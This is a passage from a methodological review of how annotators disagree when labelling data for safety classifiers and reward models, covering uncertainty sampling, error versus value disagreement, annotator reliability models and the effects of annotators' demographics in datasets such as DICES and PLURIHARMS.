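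Muhumuza and colleagues report confidence only for the classifier's mistakes. A confidence of 0.71 is too high for a post that divides people, but a developer would still select the post if most others scored 0.95, because uncertainty sampling depends on the order of the scores, not on whether they are all too high.

### Moral judgements

The link between model uncertainty and human disagreement matters most for moral dilemmas, where the evidence is less encouraging. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the proportions in which people and language models gave each verdict on a dilemma. The models' proportions were close to people's when people largely agreed, but differed by about 0.3 on average when people split almost evenly, and by 0.34 for GPT models. A difference of 0.3 turns an even split into 80–20.

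Even the best models frequently settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable", on evenly disputed dilemmas. Uncertainty sampling misses a dilemma when a model does this, however much people disagree about it, because the model's answer scores as certain. The average hides this pattern. If every model answered 80–20 on all of these dilemmas, uncertainty sampling would still find them, because 80–20 is less certain than 98–2. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in choices about who should receive a transplant, where models can look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

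One study found the reverse pattern. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compared five annotators with 35 combinations of model and prompt on whether a passage moralises, which roughly means that it uses moral values to press a demand. The models agreed on 43% of the moralising passages and 24% of the others, while the annotators agreed on 22% and 57%. The paper attributes this to models relying heavily on surface cues, such as particular words, while people also pick up implicit moralising. A developer who sampled by disagreement among those models would tend to buy labels for passages that people agree on. The test set had only 150 passages, but the result shows that model disagreement and human disagreement can have different causes even on moral material.

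Part of the difficulty is that a model's confidence in a label can mean either the chance that the label matches the majority or the share of annotators who would choose it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of an item that 60% of annotators label one way and 40% another. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the first sense but badly wrong in the second. The same paper found that models trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program can check were worse at predicting annotator disagreement than models trained on human preferences. It suggests that rewarding a single correct answer harms a model's ability to represent several debatable ones. The experiments asked models to predict disagreement and did not measure the models' own uncertainty, so the results bear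 only indirectly on uncertainty sampling.

### Reward models

In preference data, a small gap between the rewards for two replies is the natural sign of uncertainty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether small gaps identify the pairs on which people firmly disagree. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted preferences as substantially diverging when some annotators significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other. This happened on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

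They scored each method by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to diverge than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Using small reward gaps to find divisive pairs scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than picking at random. The largest reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, scored lowest. Training the Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's barely changed its score, from 0.46 to 0.44 on MultiPref and from 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2.

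The likely reason is that the smallest gaps tend to occur on ties. For one reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on pairs where their preferences diverged, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Sorting by the smallest gap therefore puts pairs that people agree are about equally good ahead of pairs they dispute. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same weakness because it does not distinguish people who are all indifferent from people with firm but opposed preferences.

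Reward models that predict a spread of opinion can separate those cases. Zhang and colleagues trained one kind to give each reply a mean reward and a variance, and to predict from these how many annotators would call two replies tied, or one slightly or significantly better. This model scores a pair as divisive when the means are close and the variances are large. Another kind predicts how likely annotators are to give a reply each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the reply as divisive when both 1 and 5 are likely. These models and an earlier version of the mean-and-variance method scored from 0.55 to 0.65. At 0.65, a diverging pair outranks a non-diverging one about two times in three, which is an improvement but leaves many errors.

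Language model judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, judges given a standard prompt picked a winner for 74% of pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged, 73% of pairs on which annotators agreed about the winner, and only 43% of pairs that annotators agreed were ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%. A "tie" verdict is thus a reasonable sign of indifference but a poor sign of disagreement. Even when a method finds disagreement in this data, most of it concerns matters such as length, format and how to read a vague prompt.

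### How far training labels explain the pattern

Singh and Pakrashi blame hard labels, which do not record annotators' disagreement. On the *level* of confidence, the studies of hate speech and offence support this explanation. Classifiers trained on majority labels were overconfident on disputed posts, and training on the annotators' disagreement reduced that overconfidence.

The labels' effect on the *ranking* is less clear. In Inoshita and Ueno's emotion test, majority labels again did slightly better than soft labels on a second set of comments, though both correlations were lower (0.42 for majority labels and 0.34 for soft labels). On the first set, the simpler methods they tried reached correlations of only 0.21 to 0.36, compared with roughly 0.5 for their main method. The method of estimating uncertainty therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of label. Because the correlations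 are across emotions, they don't show whether the model can pick out the particular comments people disagree about.

The comparison between faces and objects doesn't isolate the effect of labels either. Alignment was better for faces, where the training labels were majority votes, than for objects, where each training image had a single label. This is some evidence against majority voting being the main obstacle, but people also disagree much more about expressions than about animals and vehicles, so there is more disagreement for any measure of uncertainty to detect.

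Zhang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they changed the labels while keeping the dataset and the model's form fixed. Individual labels helped a reward model that could represent disagreement, but not one that could output only a single score per reply.

### When contested items dominate the selection

To find contested replies, a safety classifier should therefore be trained on labels that preserve disagreement, either through soft labels or through small panels like ShieldGemma's. It should also be trained on enough clear cases to classify them confidently, so that unfamiliar replies do not fill the queue. And it has to detect what makes a reply divisive, which the models in the moralisation study apparently could not do. A varied committee of language models, such as the six that chose conversations for AICompanionBench, has the best direct support, from the experiment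 with crowd workers.

Uncertainty sampling tends to pass over contested replies when large panels have turned them into confident majority labels, or when a language model has a firm default on a moral question. A committee of models also passes over them if all its members share the same default. In reward modelling, the pairs passed over are often ones that divide people but have a clear average winner, while pairs that nobody feels strongly about use up the labelling budget.

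How much of the selection is contested also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model flags contested items as uncertain r times as often as uncontested ones, and that a share b of the pool is contested. The contested share of the flagged items is then

rb / (rb + 1 − b).

The image and political-text studies point to an r of about 3.

| Contested share of the pool | Contested share of flagged items, if r = 3 |
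|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 72% | 89% |

The last row nearly reproduces the 88% for faces. The first row is more realistic for a chatbot whose replies are mostly harmless, and its percentage is well below the 60% assumed in the invented example that introduced the three links. Reaching 60% from a base rate of 10% would require an r of 13.5. A developer who queries only the most uncertain items may get a ratio higher than 3, because the image figures count every item on which the models disagreed at all. However, none of these studies measures the ratio for a safety classifier in use.

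About 6% of the purchased labels would depend on who was asked if the lower figure is right and the example's other assumptions hold (half of the disputes concern values, and a different pool of labelers would flip half of those labels). That is less than half of the original 15%, but still two and a half times the 2.5% under random selection.

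## Telling error from ambiguity, taste and values

Annotators give the same reply conflicting labels mainly because of error, ambiguity, taste or values. Buying more labels has a different effect in each case.

Annotation errors are slips, such as accidentally marking a lentil soup recipe "unsafe", and other annotators can outvote them. If each annotator independently mislabels one reply in ten, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three annotators and 0.9% with five.

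An item is ambiguous when it or its instructions can be read in more than one way. For example, a user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply describes the server's virtues, and the other displays a command prompt and asks what to do next. People can choose different replies because they understood the request differently. More labels show how common each reading is, but only a clearer request would end the disagreement.

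Annotators with different tastes can interpret a request the same way and still prefer different replies. Another user wants a recipe for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and some people prefer one poem while others prefer another. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how people are split, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement. Such preferences can be quite systematic. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared stories and were unanimous when one was clearly better. Otherwise they often disagreed because they gave different weight to qualities such as narrative clarity and emotional immediacy. For six of the seven, overall preference matched one quality far more closely than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83).

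Annotators may disagree because their values differ. For example, they may be split between two replies to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one that rejects the idea and one that lists some ways. Collecting more labels only measures the split, and a different pool of annotators may split differently. Someone who objects to hitting dogs usually thinks everyone should object, whereas someone who prefers one poem about beans to another doesn't usually think everyone should share that preference. Label counts can't reveal this difference, because taste and values both produce steady disagreement among careful people.

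### What divides people in preference data

The database, bean and pet examples come from the datasets Zhang and colleagues used to test reward models. To find out why annotators disagreed, they examined the pairs on which people preferred different replies, leaving out those where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The earlier figures of 11% and 15% are lower because they count only pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

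The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 of these pairs per dataset, and three of them then used it to code 50 new pairs from each. They often differed about why the annotators had disagreed. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

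| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse | 20% | 0% |

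The columns add up to 161% and 162% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. For example, a dispute over a refusal may be counted twice, once for the reason behind the refusal and once for the kinds of reply available.

The "errors" row refers to the chatbot's mistakes, which some annotators miss or mind less than others. The table has no row for annotation error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but their method can't establish this. The coders inferred the reasons for disagreement from the replies, and the original annotators never confirmed them. If two replies differ in length, a coder can cite verbosity as the cause even when an annotator misclicked.

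*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that discarding disagreement in preference data as annotation error risks erasing the pluralism of human values. Some pairs do carry that risk, but the frequencies suggest that much of the disagreement a developer would discard concerns length and layout.

Safety is the clearest value category in the table. It accounts for 16% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 6% of all pairs there, and none in HelpSteer2. The samples are small, and finding no cases among 50 pairs is still compatible with a true share of about 6%. The MultiPref figure could also be too low, because some disputes between two refusals may involve values. For example, one user asks why Latinos are privileged. The first reply says that all people can experience both privilege and oppression, and the second says that Latinos are not privileged. An annotator might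 choose between them based on tone or politics.

The value share therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the pool. It should be higher among the borderline replies that a safety classifier queries than among general requests to a chatbot. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Sandri and colleagues found subjectivity to be the dominant source of disagreement in a study of offensive language. This offers some support, although "subjectivity" may cover taste as well as values.

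If half of all disputes concern values, as the running estimate assumed, about 6% of the purchased labels depend on who was asked. If only 16% do, as in MultiPref, the figure falls to 2%, and with HelpSteer2's prompts it would be close to zero.

### The circularity problem

Gruber and colleagues point out that it is circular to treat disagreement itself as the sign of a subjective task instead of coding its causes. People infer that a task is subjective because annotators disagree, and then use its subjectivity to explain how much of the disagreement is genuine. The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion when annotators label cats and dogs, because the task seems objective and people assume that any disagreement must be error.

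A researcher can therefore reach either conclusion from the same labels, depending on what they assume. Suppose 30% of annotators call the joke about a religion safe. A researcher who assumes that offence is subjective will treat that label as a minority view, while one who assumes that the policy has one correct application will treat it as a mistake.

Gruber and colleagues distinguish subjectivity from ambiguity, though they don't offer a way to measure subjectivity. Annotators can disagree on a subjective question while each has a fixed answer, but on an ambiguous question the same annotator's answer tends to vary too. They expect the two to be entangled in practice. Still, the distinction suggests a way to tell error, ambiguity and subjectivity apart, which is to collect more than one label from each person. The addition could be a reason, a second judgement, or an answer to a question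 whose correct label is known.

### Asking annotators to check their own labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents the most thorough attempt to separate error from real variation. In its task, natural language inference, annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 items from a collection on which people had already disagreed. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

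In one item, annotators judged whether the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each implies that they can cost as much as $5. Two said that the text leaves this open, one said that it follows, and one saw a contradiction. The last two both rejected their own explanations in the second round, so both labels counted as errors. But two of the three annotators who had not chosen contradiction found the case for it reasonable, so other people may defend a label that its own annotator has withdrawn.

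Annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations, affecting 188 of the 500 items. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. If each item must have at least one label, roughly a third of the extra labels were errors and the rest were kept. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels reduces disagreement.

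A second look can also change judgements that were not mistakes. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored some texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Scores changed most on the texts with the largest initial disagreement. Corrected mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because unusually large gaps tend to shrink when measured again.

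Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data using two definitions of error. When an error was a label that departed from the consensus, the odds of error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When it was a label that its own annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators disagreed more on ambiguous items but were less likely to reject their own labels, which suggests that they had coherent but different readings.

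The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. The four annotators also differed greatly in how often they rejected their own work, and someone who rarely admits mistakes looks the same in this data as someone who rarely makes them. Chew and colleagues present their results as evidence of real variation, but not as proof. Two annotators may agree because they share a perspective, but they may also share a crude shortcut or have learned from the same guidelines.

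A second round would remove slips from a safety classifier's labels. It wouldn't sort the remaining disputes into ambiguity, taste and values, although the written explanations would help a reader do so. The process also takes a lot of time. Each of the four VariErr annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for a combined total of nearly 20 minutes per item.

Automatic detection would be cheaper, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that it confuses error with variation. They used several methods to rank the 878 distinct labels from most to least likely to be an error, and scored the rankings by average precision, where 100 is perfect and a random order gets 14.7. Methods that track how a classifier learns each label during training scored between 17.7 and 22.8. GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, scored 31.3, and ranking labels by how many of the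 other annotators' judgements supported them scored 46.5. Current language models may do better than GPT-4.

Even the best of these rankings had only 47 real errors in its top 100 labels. Nearly all of the other 53 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. A developer who deleted the top 100 would remove about as much legitimate disagreement as error.

### Asking the same person twice

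Repeat labelling is simpler, since it needs no explanations. The annotator labels the same item again after enough time to forget the first answer. For one item, let p be the probability that a given annotator says "unsafe" on any occasion, and let m be the average of p over the pool. Then:

- Two answers from the same annotator conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), averaged over annotators.
- Answers from two different annotators conflict with probability 2m(1 − m).

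The second probability exceeds the first by exactly 2Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p between annotators. This difference is zero if all annotators have the same p, as is the information that an annotator's identity gives about a label. If each annotator has a fixed opinion, the difference accounts for all the disagreement between annotators. A similar subtraction works with three or more labels.

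Abercrombie and colleagues collected the necessary data for *Consistency is Key* (2025). Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then relabelled them two weeks later. The researchers had picked items with high disagreement in existing datasets. The last column of the table shows the result of the subtraction for their data, as a share of all conflicts between annotators.

| Task | Conflict with own earlier label | Conflict with another annotator | Share due to stable differences |
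|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 25.6% | 31.7% | 19% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 30.8% | 36.4% | 15% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 27.4% | 41.4% | 34% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 19.5% | 23.8% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 25.8% | 33.3% | 23% |

On offensive posts, about four-fifths of the disagreement between annotators was matched by inconsistency between the same person's two answers. This is evidence against the claim that contested items mostly reveal differences in values. Stable differences between annotators made up a larger share of the disagreement in the inference task, which people usually regard as more objective. However, the experiment was small, and some of the inconsistency may have been inattention. The calculation also assumes that each annotator's two answers are independent, so it would overstate the stability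 of annotators who remembered their first answer and understate that of annotators who had changed their minds.

Annotators can be much steadier than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by a third of a point or less on average, but different annotators' ratings of meaning correlated at only 0.445.

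People can also change their answers without being careless. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same moral scenarios to people repeatedly. Most participants gave the same answer more than 90% of the time overall, but they were significantly less stable on the controversial scenarios, where individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%. Someone who finds both sides persuasive may answer differently on different days. But an annotator who has misunderstood the safety policy will give the same wrong answer every time.

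*Consistency is Key* had proposed diagnosing items by combining the two kinds of agreement. An item would be subjective if annotators agreed with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they did neither. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers in language technology marked the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the agreement figures, but the researchers also agreed little with each other, scoring 0.26 on the offensive posts and 0.02 on the referring expressions. The proposal may therefore be wrong, or the researchers' marks may have been too unreliable to test it.

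### Attention checks and reliability scores

Developers also screen for unreliable annotators. An attention check is an item with a known answer, such as two identical replies that an annotator should rate the same. It can catch someone who isn't reading, but conscientious annotators sometimes fail one, and those who pass can still make mistakes on other items. A contested value question cannot serve as an attention check. If the developer decides that the joke about a religion is "unsafe" and excludes everyone who disagrees, the check measures whether annotators agree with the developer, not whether they are paying attention.

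Reliability models don't need known answers. Xu and Jurgens describe the models' common assumption that each item has one hidden true label and disagreement is noise around it. In MACE, a widely used example, each annotator has a competence, which is the probability of deliberately giving the true label. Otherwise, the annotator picks a label by habit, regardless of the item. The model estimates the true labels and competences together, so annotators who often disagree with the estimated labels get low scores.

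A simplified case shows how this penalises a consistent minority. Suppose 80% of the annotators share one outlook and 20% another, and the two groups give opposite labels on 25 of 100 replies. The model takes the majority's label as true, so a careful member of the minority matches the "truth" on 75 replies. If the model treats careless answers as coin flips, competence c satisfies c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.75, which gives c = 0.5. A member of the majority who flips a coin on 40 of the replies without reading them will match on about 80, which gives a higher competence of 0.6.

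*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators with the same 80–20 split. As the share of divisive items grew, MACE and other models that assume one true label per item increasingly failed to recover the minority's opinion. The paper's own model estimates a separate true label for each group, so it compares annotators with others in their group. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

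The simulation suited the model because everyone in a group held the same opinion. The model also requires data on who belongs to which group, and enough labels from each. With five labels per item, it recovered the minority's opinion 92% of the time when the minority was 30% of the pool. When the minority was 10% of the pool, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. This is unsurprising, because five annotators drawn from such a pool include nobody from the minority 59% of the time. On real data, the model improved predictions of how demographic groups judged politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

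Real annotators also behave differently from the careless ones that these models assume. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE and two other filters on datasets whose creators had already identified spammers, people who answer without doing the task. In one of these datasets, DICES-350, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, judged the safety of the same 350 items. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can match the majority more often than a sincere dissenter's answers do.

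As a result, the filters often removed dissenters and kept spammers. Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators helped a little on DICES-350 with two of the three filters. In the other dataset, a survey of crowd workers' opinions, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone would have. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. The list of spammers may contain errors, because it came from manual checks that relied partly on how people had labelled. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as time spent on the task and unambiguous test questions.

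Uncertainty sampling makes the problem worse by raising the share of divisive items. In the simplified case, a quarter of the replies divided the two groups. If the classifier flags divisive replies three times as often as others, they become half of what annotators see. A careful member of the minority then matches the majority on only half the replies, the same as someone flipping a coin, and that member's estimated competence drops to zero. Scoring reliability only on replies with undisputed answers, such as the soup recipe, would distinguish the careful annotator from the coin flipper. Uncertainty sampling rarely selects such replies, so the developer has to add them.

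## How much annotators' backgrounds explain their labels

A developer hiring an annotator often knows the person's age, gender, race and country, but cannot know how that person will label a joke about a religion. If these traits predict labels, recruiting a different mix of people will shift the labels in a predictable direction. Otherwise, a different mix may still change the labels, but nobody could predict the direction.

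### Group averages and individual answers

The group gap is the difference between two groups' shares choosing a given label on the same item. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of women and men, and 70% of the women but only 50% of the men mark the joke unsafe. The group gap is 20 percentage points, but knowing an annotator's gender doesn't help the developer guess that annotator's label. The best guess is "unsafe" whether or not the developer knows the gender, and it is right 60% of the time, averaging 70% for women and 50% for men. The label has 0.97 bits of entropy, and knowing the annotator's gender reduces that by 0.03 bits.

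It is an ecological fallacy to conclude that a particular woman finds the joke unsafe because most women do, since a group's average doesn't settle what any one member thinks. It is also a mistake to conclude that groups don't differ because predictions about individuals are poor. Some researchers measure the gaps between groups and others measure how well they can predict individuals' labels, and a gap as large as this one can exist even when those predictions fail.

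### Safety judgements of chatbot conversations

The best-known data on demographic groups and safety labels come from Google's DICES project. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the first set, American annotators, roughly balanced by race and age group, each judged all 350 conversations. After the 19 suspected spammers described earlier were removed, 104 annotators remained. The second set had 990 conversations, each judged 60 to 70 times by annotators from the United States and India. An annotator was counted as rating a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions (24 in the second set) about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy.

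Removing unreliable annotators could have hidden group differences, because one sign of unreliability was frequent disagreement with the other annotators. In the set of 350, though, the team removed similar shares of Black, White, Asian and multiracial annotators (17–21%) and none of the 22 Latine annotators.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined both sets, for a total of 252 annotators and about 101,000 judgements. They used a multilevel model, which estimates a separate baseline for each annotator and each conversation, so one unusually strict annotator is less likely to be mistaken for a group difference. The table shows results from their simpler model, in which traits do not interact. An effect above 1 means the group was more likely to answer "unsafe" than the comparison group. The last column converts the effect into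 the group's probability of answering "unsafe" for a conversation that a typical member of the comparison group has a 25% chance of calling unsafe.

| Group (comparison group) | Effect, with 95% interval | Chance of "unsafe", against 25% |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian (White) | 3.08 (2.17–4.39) | 67% |
| Indigenous (White) | 2.27 (1.24–4.23) | 56% |
| Latine (White) | 1.28 (0.89–1.86) | 34% |
| Black (White) | 1.14 (0.78–1.70) | 29% |
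| East Asian (White) | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 9% |
| Women (men) | 1.25 (0.98–1.59) | 33% |

These effects are exponentiated coefficients from a probit model, although the paper reports them as odds ratios. The true odds ratios are somewhat further from 1. Younger annotators also marked more conversations unsafe than older ones, and this trend was among the most certain results (0.67 for increasing age, interval 0.61 to 0.74).

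Some of these differences are large, but the largest is hard to interpret. Many of the annotators lived in India and the model doesn't include country, so the South Asian effect may partly reflect living in India. The estimate of the Indigenous effect is based on ten people.

People with the same recorded traits also differed widely. On the conversation with a 25% chance of "unsafe", an annotator one standard deviation more severe than others with the same traits would have a 59% chance of choosing that label, and one a standard deviation more lenient would have a 6% chance. Only the effect of being South Asian is larger than one standard deviation of this individual variation.

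Homan and colleagues put the most emphasis on intersections, meaning combinations of traits whose effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The evidence for these is uneven. East Asian women were less likely to answer "unsafe" than their race and gender would separately suggest (0.47, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.93, where 1 means no intersectional effect). The abstract also singles out South Asian women, but the interval around their estimate of 1.56 runs from 0.87 to 2.83 and so includes 1. The estimate for Indigenous annotators without a college education is about 3.1, but its interval of 0.8 to 15.7 also includes 1 and is too wide to establish the size of any effect.

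Homan and colleagues also conclude that race has clear effects only in combination with other traits. This is partly because, once a model includes interactions between race and gender, age and education, its "race" coefficient describes race differences within one reference category, such as men, rather than an average over everyone. Using the simpler model without these interactions, they did find an average difference for three groups. They acknowledge that adding the interactions barely improved the model's predictions.

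Professional role may matter as much as any of these traits. A trust-and-safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert label contradicted the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts also write the guidelines, so some of the difference may come from knowing the policy better rather than from holding different values.

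### Many labels from few people

DICES conversations vary from banter to extreme provocation. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) focuses on prompts whose harmfulness is disputed. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to a chatbot, from completely harmless to plainly harmful, then selected 150 prompts, mostly of intermediate harm. A hundred American annotators rated every prompt from 0 to 100 and answered questionnaires about their demographics, values, empathy and moral outlook.

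The annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included trait interactions. Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm involved, explained 27.3%. Annotators who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more gave higher ratings. Those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not kept as separate predictors, though the weight annotators gave to harm to children varied slightly by race.

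Li and colleagues describe the effect of annotators' traits as small but systematic. They point out that traits could never explain much of the total variation, because most of it is between prompts, and that ten of the thirteen traits they tested were statistically significant. The first point is fair. The second is weaker than it looks, because their model gave each prompt its own baseline but did not give each annotator one. If one habitually severe person rates 150 prompts, the model treats those ratings as 150 separate pieces of evidence that people with that person's traits are severe.

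By a rough calculation, thirteen traits assigned at random to 100 people would, on average, explain about 13% of the variance in those people's average ratings. If differences between people made up a fifth of the total variance, the random traits would explain 2.6% of the total. The real traits explained 2.3%, which is poor evidence that they matter, though it doesn't rule out that they do.

An annotator's own earlier ratings were much more informative. Given 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points. The error was 25.4 points when the model instead received everyone's average ratings for the same 100 prompts.

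The same statistical problem appears in data on sexism. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025). Six people had labelled each tweet as sexist or not. When the researchers treated every label as independent, each demographic trait looked highly significant, but gender and age stopped being significant once each tweet and each of about 650 annotators had a separate baseline.

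One striking result remained, an odds ratio of 5.50 for Black annotators compared with White ones. It provides almost no evidence about race, though Mohammadi and colleagues interpret it as Black annotators being more sensitive to sexism because of their experience of discrimination. All 35 Black annotators in the analysis lived in Africa, and the model has a separate odds ratio of 0.06 for living there. Multiplying the two ratios shows that the odds of a Black annotator in this dataset calling a tweet sexist were about 0.3 times those of a similar White European. The figure of 5.50 depends on a comparison with the only White annotators in Africa, five people aged 46 or over.

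Who labels a tweet matters more than the paper's other headline finding suggests, though the annotator's demographics matter less. The paper attributes 92% of the variance to tweets and up to 8% to demographics, but the 92% combines all the baselines, including those of the annotators. By the paper's own estimates, differences between tweets make up about 79% of the variance, differences between annotators 13%, and language 1%. The remaining 8% is random variation that the model assumes in every label. Applying the demographic coefficients to the annotators listed in the paper gives demographics a share of about 0.5% of the total variance, or 4% of the stable differences between annotators.

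Annotators' backgrounds might make a larger difference to political labels, but the available sample is tiny. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 American election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, with three workers per post. The paper describes demographics and political ideology as systematic sources of subjectivity. With 34 people, however, a correlation between a trait and a labelling habit has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A true correlation of 0.2 would reach that threshold only about one time in five. Having thousands of labels doesn't solve this, because party affiliation varies only between workers. We therefore can't tell from these data whether politics has a weak or moderate influence on such labels.

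### Predicting people the model has not met

Another test of background is whether it helps predict the labels of new annotators. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues did this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. The annotators judged how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, how polite an email was, whether a tweet was positive or negative, and whether a conversation from the smaller DICES set was safe. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict individual labels from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and the annotator's ID number.

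The first test used new texts labelled by annotators who were already in the model's training data. Demographics improved the predictions a little on every task. Annotators' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to those numbers made no substantial difference.

When the annotators were new as well, the advantage of demographics almost disappeared. An identification number cannot help predict the labels of someone new, but demographics should if traits and labels are really linked. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains from demographics were largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, with no consistent gains for people with common combinations. The model had been using rare combinations to identify individuals. For example, it learned how the one Pacific Islander in his late forties with a high-school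 education labels, without learning anything about Pacific Islanders in general.

This is strong evidence against using a few traits to stand in for a person. Mohammadi and colleagues reached a similar result by telling language models to answer as someone with a given age, gender, ethnicity, education and region. The instruction barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on sexist tweets, and it lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 64% to 58% in Spanish.

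The result from Orlikowski and colleagues is weaker evidence against group gaps, because they scored the model on whether it guessed the right label. In the joke example, a 20-point gap did not change the best guess. For the safety task, the model also had only 86 annotators to learn from. Orlikowski and colleagues cite, but do not resolve, a conflicting result from *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023), in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and annotator ID numbers made them worse.

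### Wording and attitudes

A group of annotators may differ from others on some items but not on average. For example, if older annotators are harsher on slurs and more lenient on sarcasm, the two differences can cancel out. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (*Who and What?*, 2026) looked for such patterns by combining annotators' traits with more than 300 features of the text, such as the number of hateful words or named people. They gave each annotator and each item a separate baseline, and used a statistical method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero.

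In a set of 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness by 262 people, no annotator trait had an effect of its own that survived the analysis. Of the seven effects that did survive, five came from the text alone and two from combinations of text and annotator. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and women and men responded differently to comments that named people. No trait's own effect survived in a second dataset either, in which 1,385 annotators rated social media comments for hate speech.

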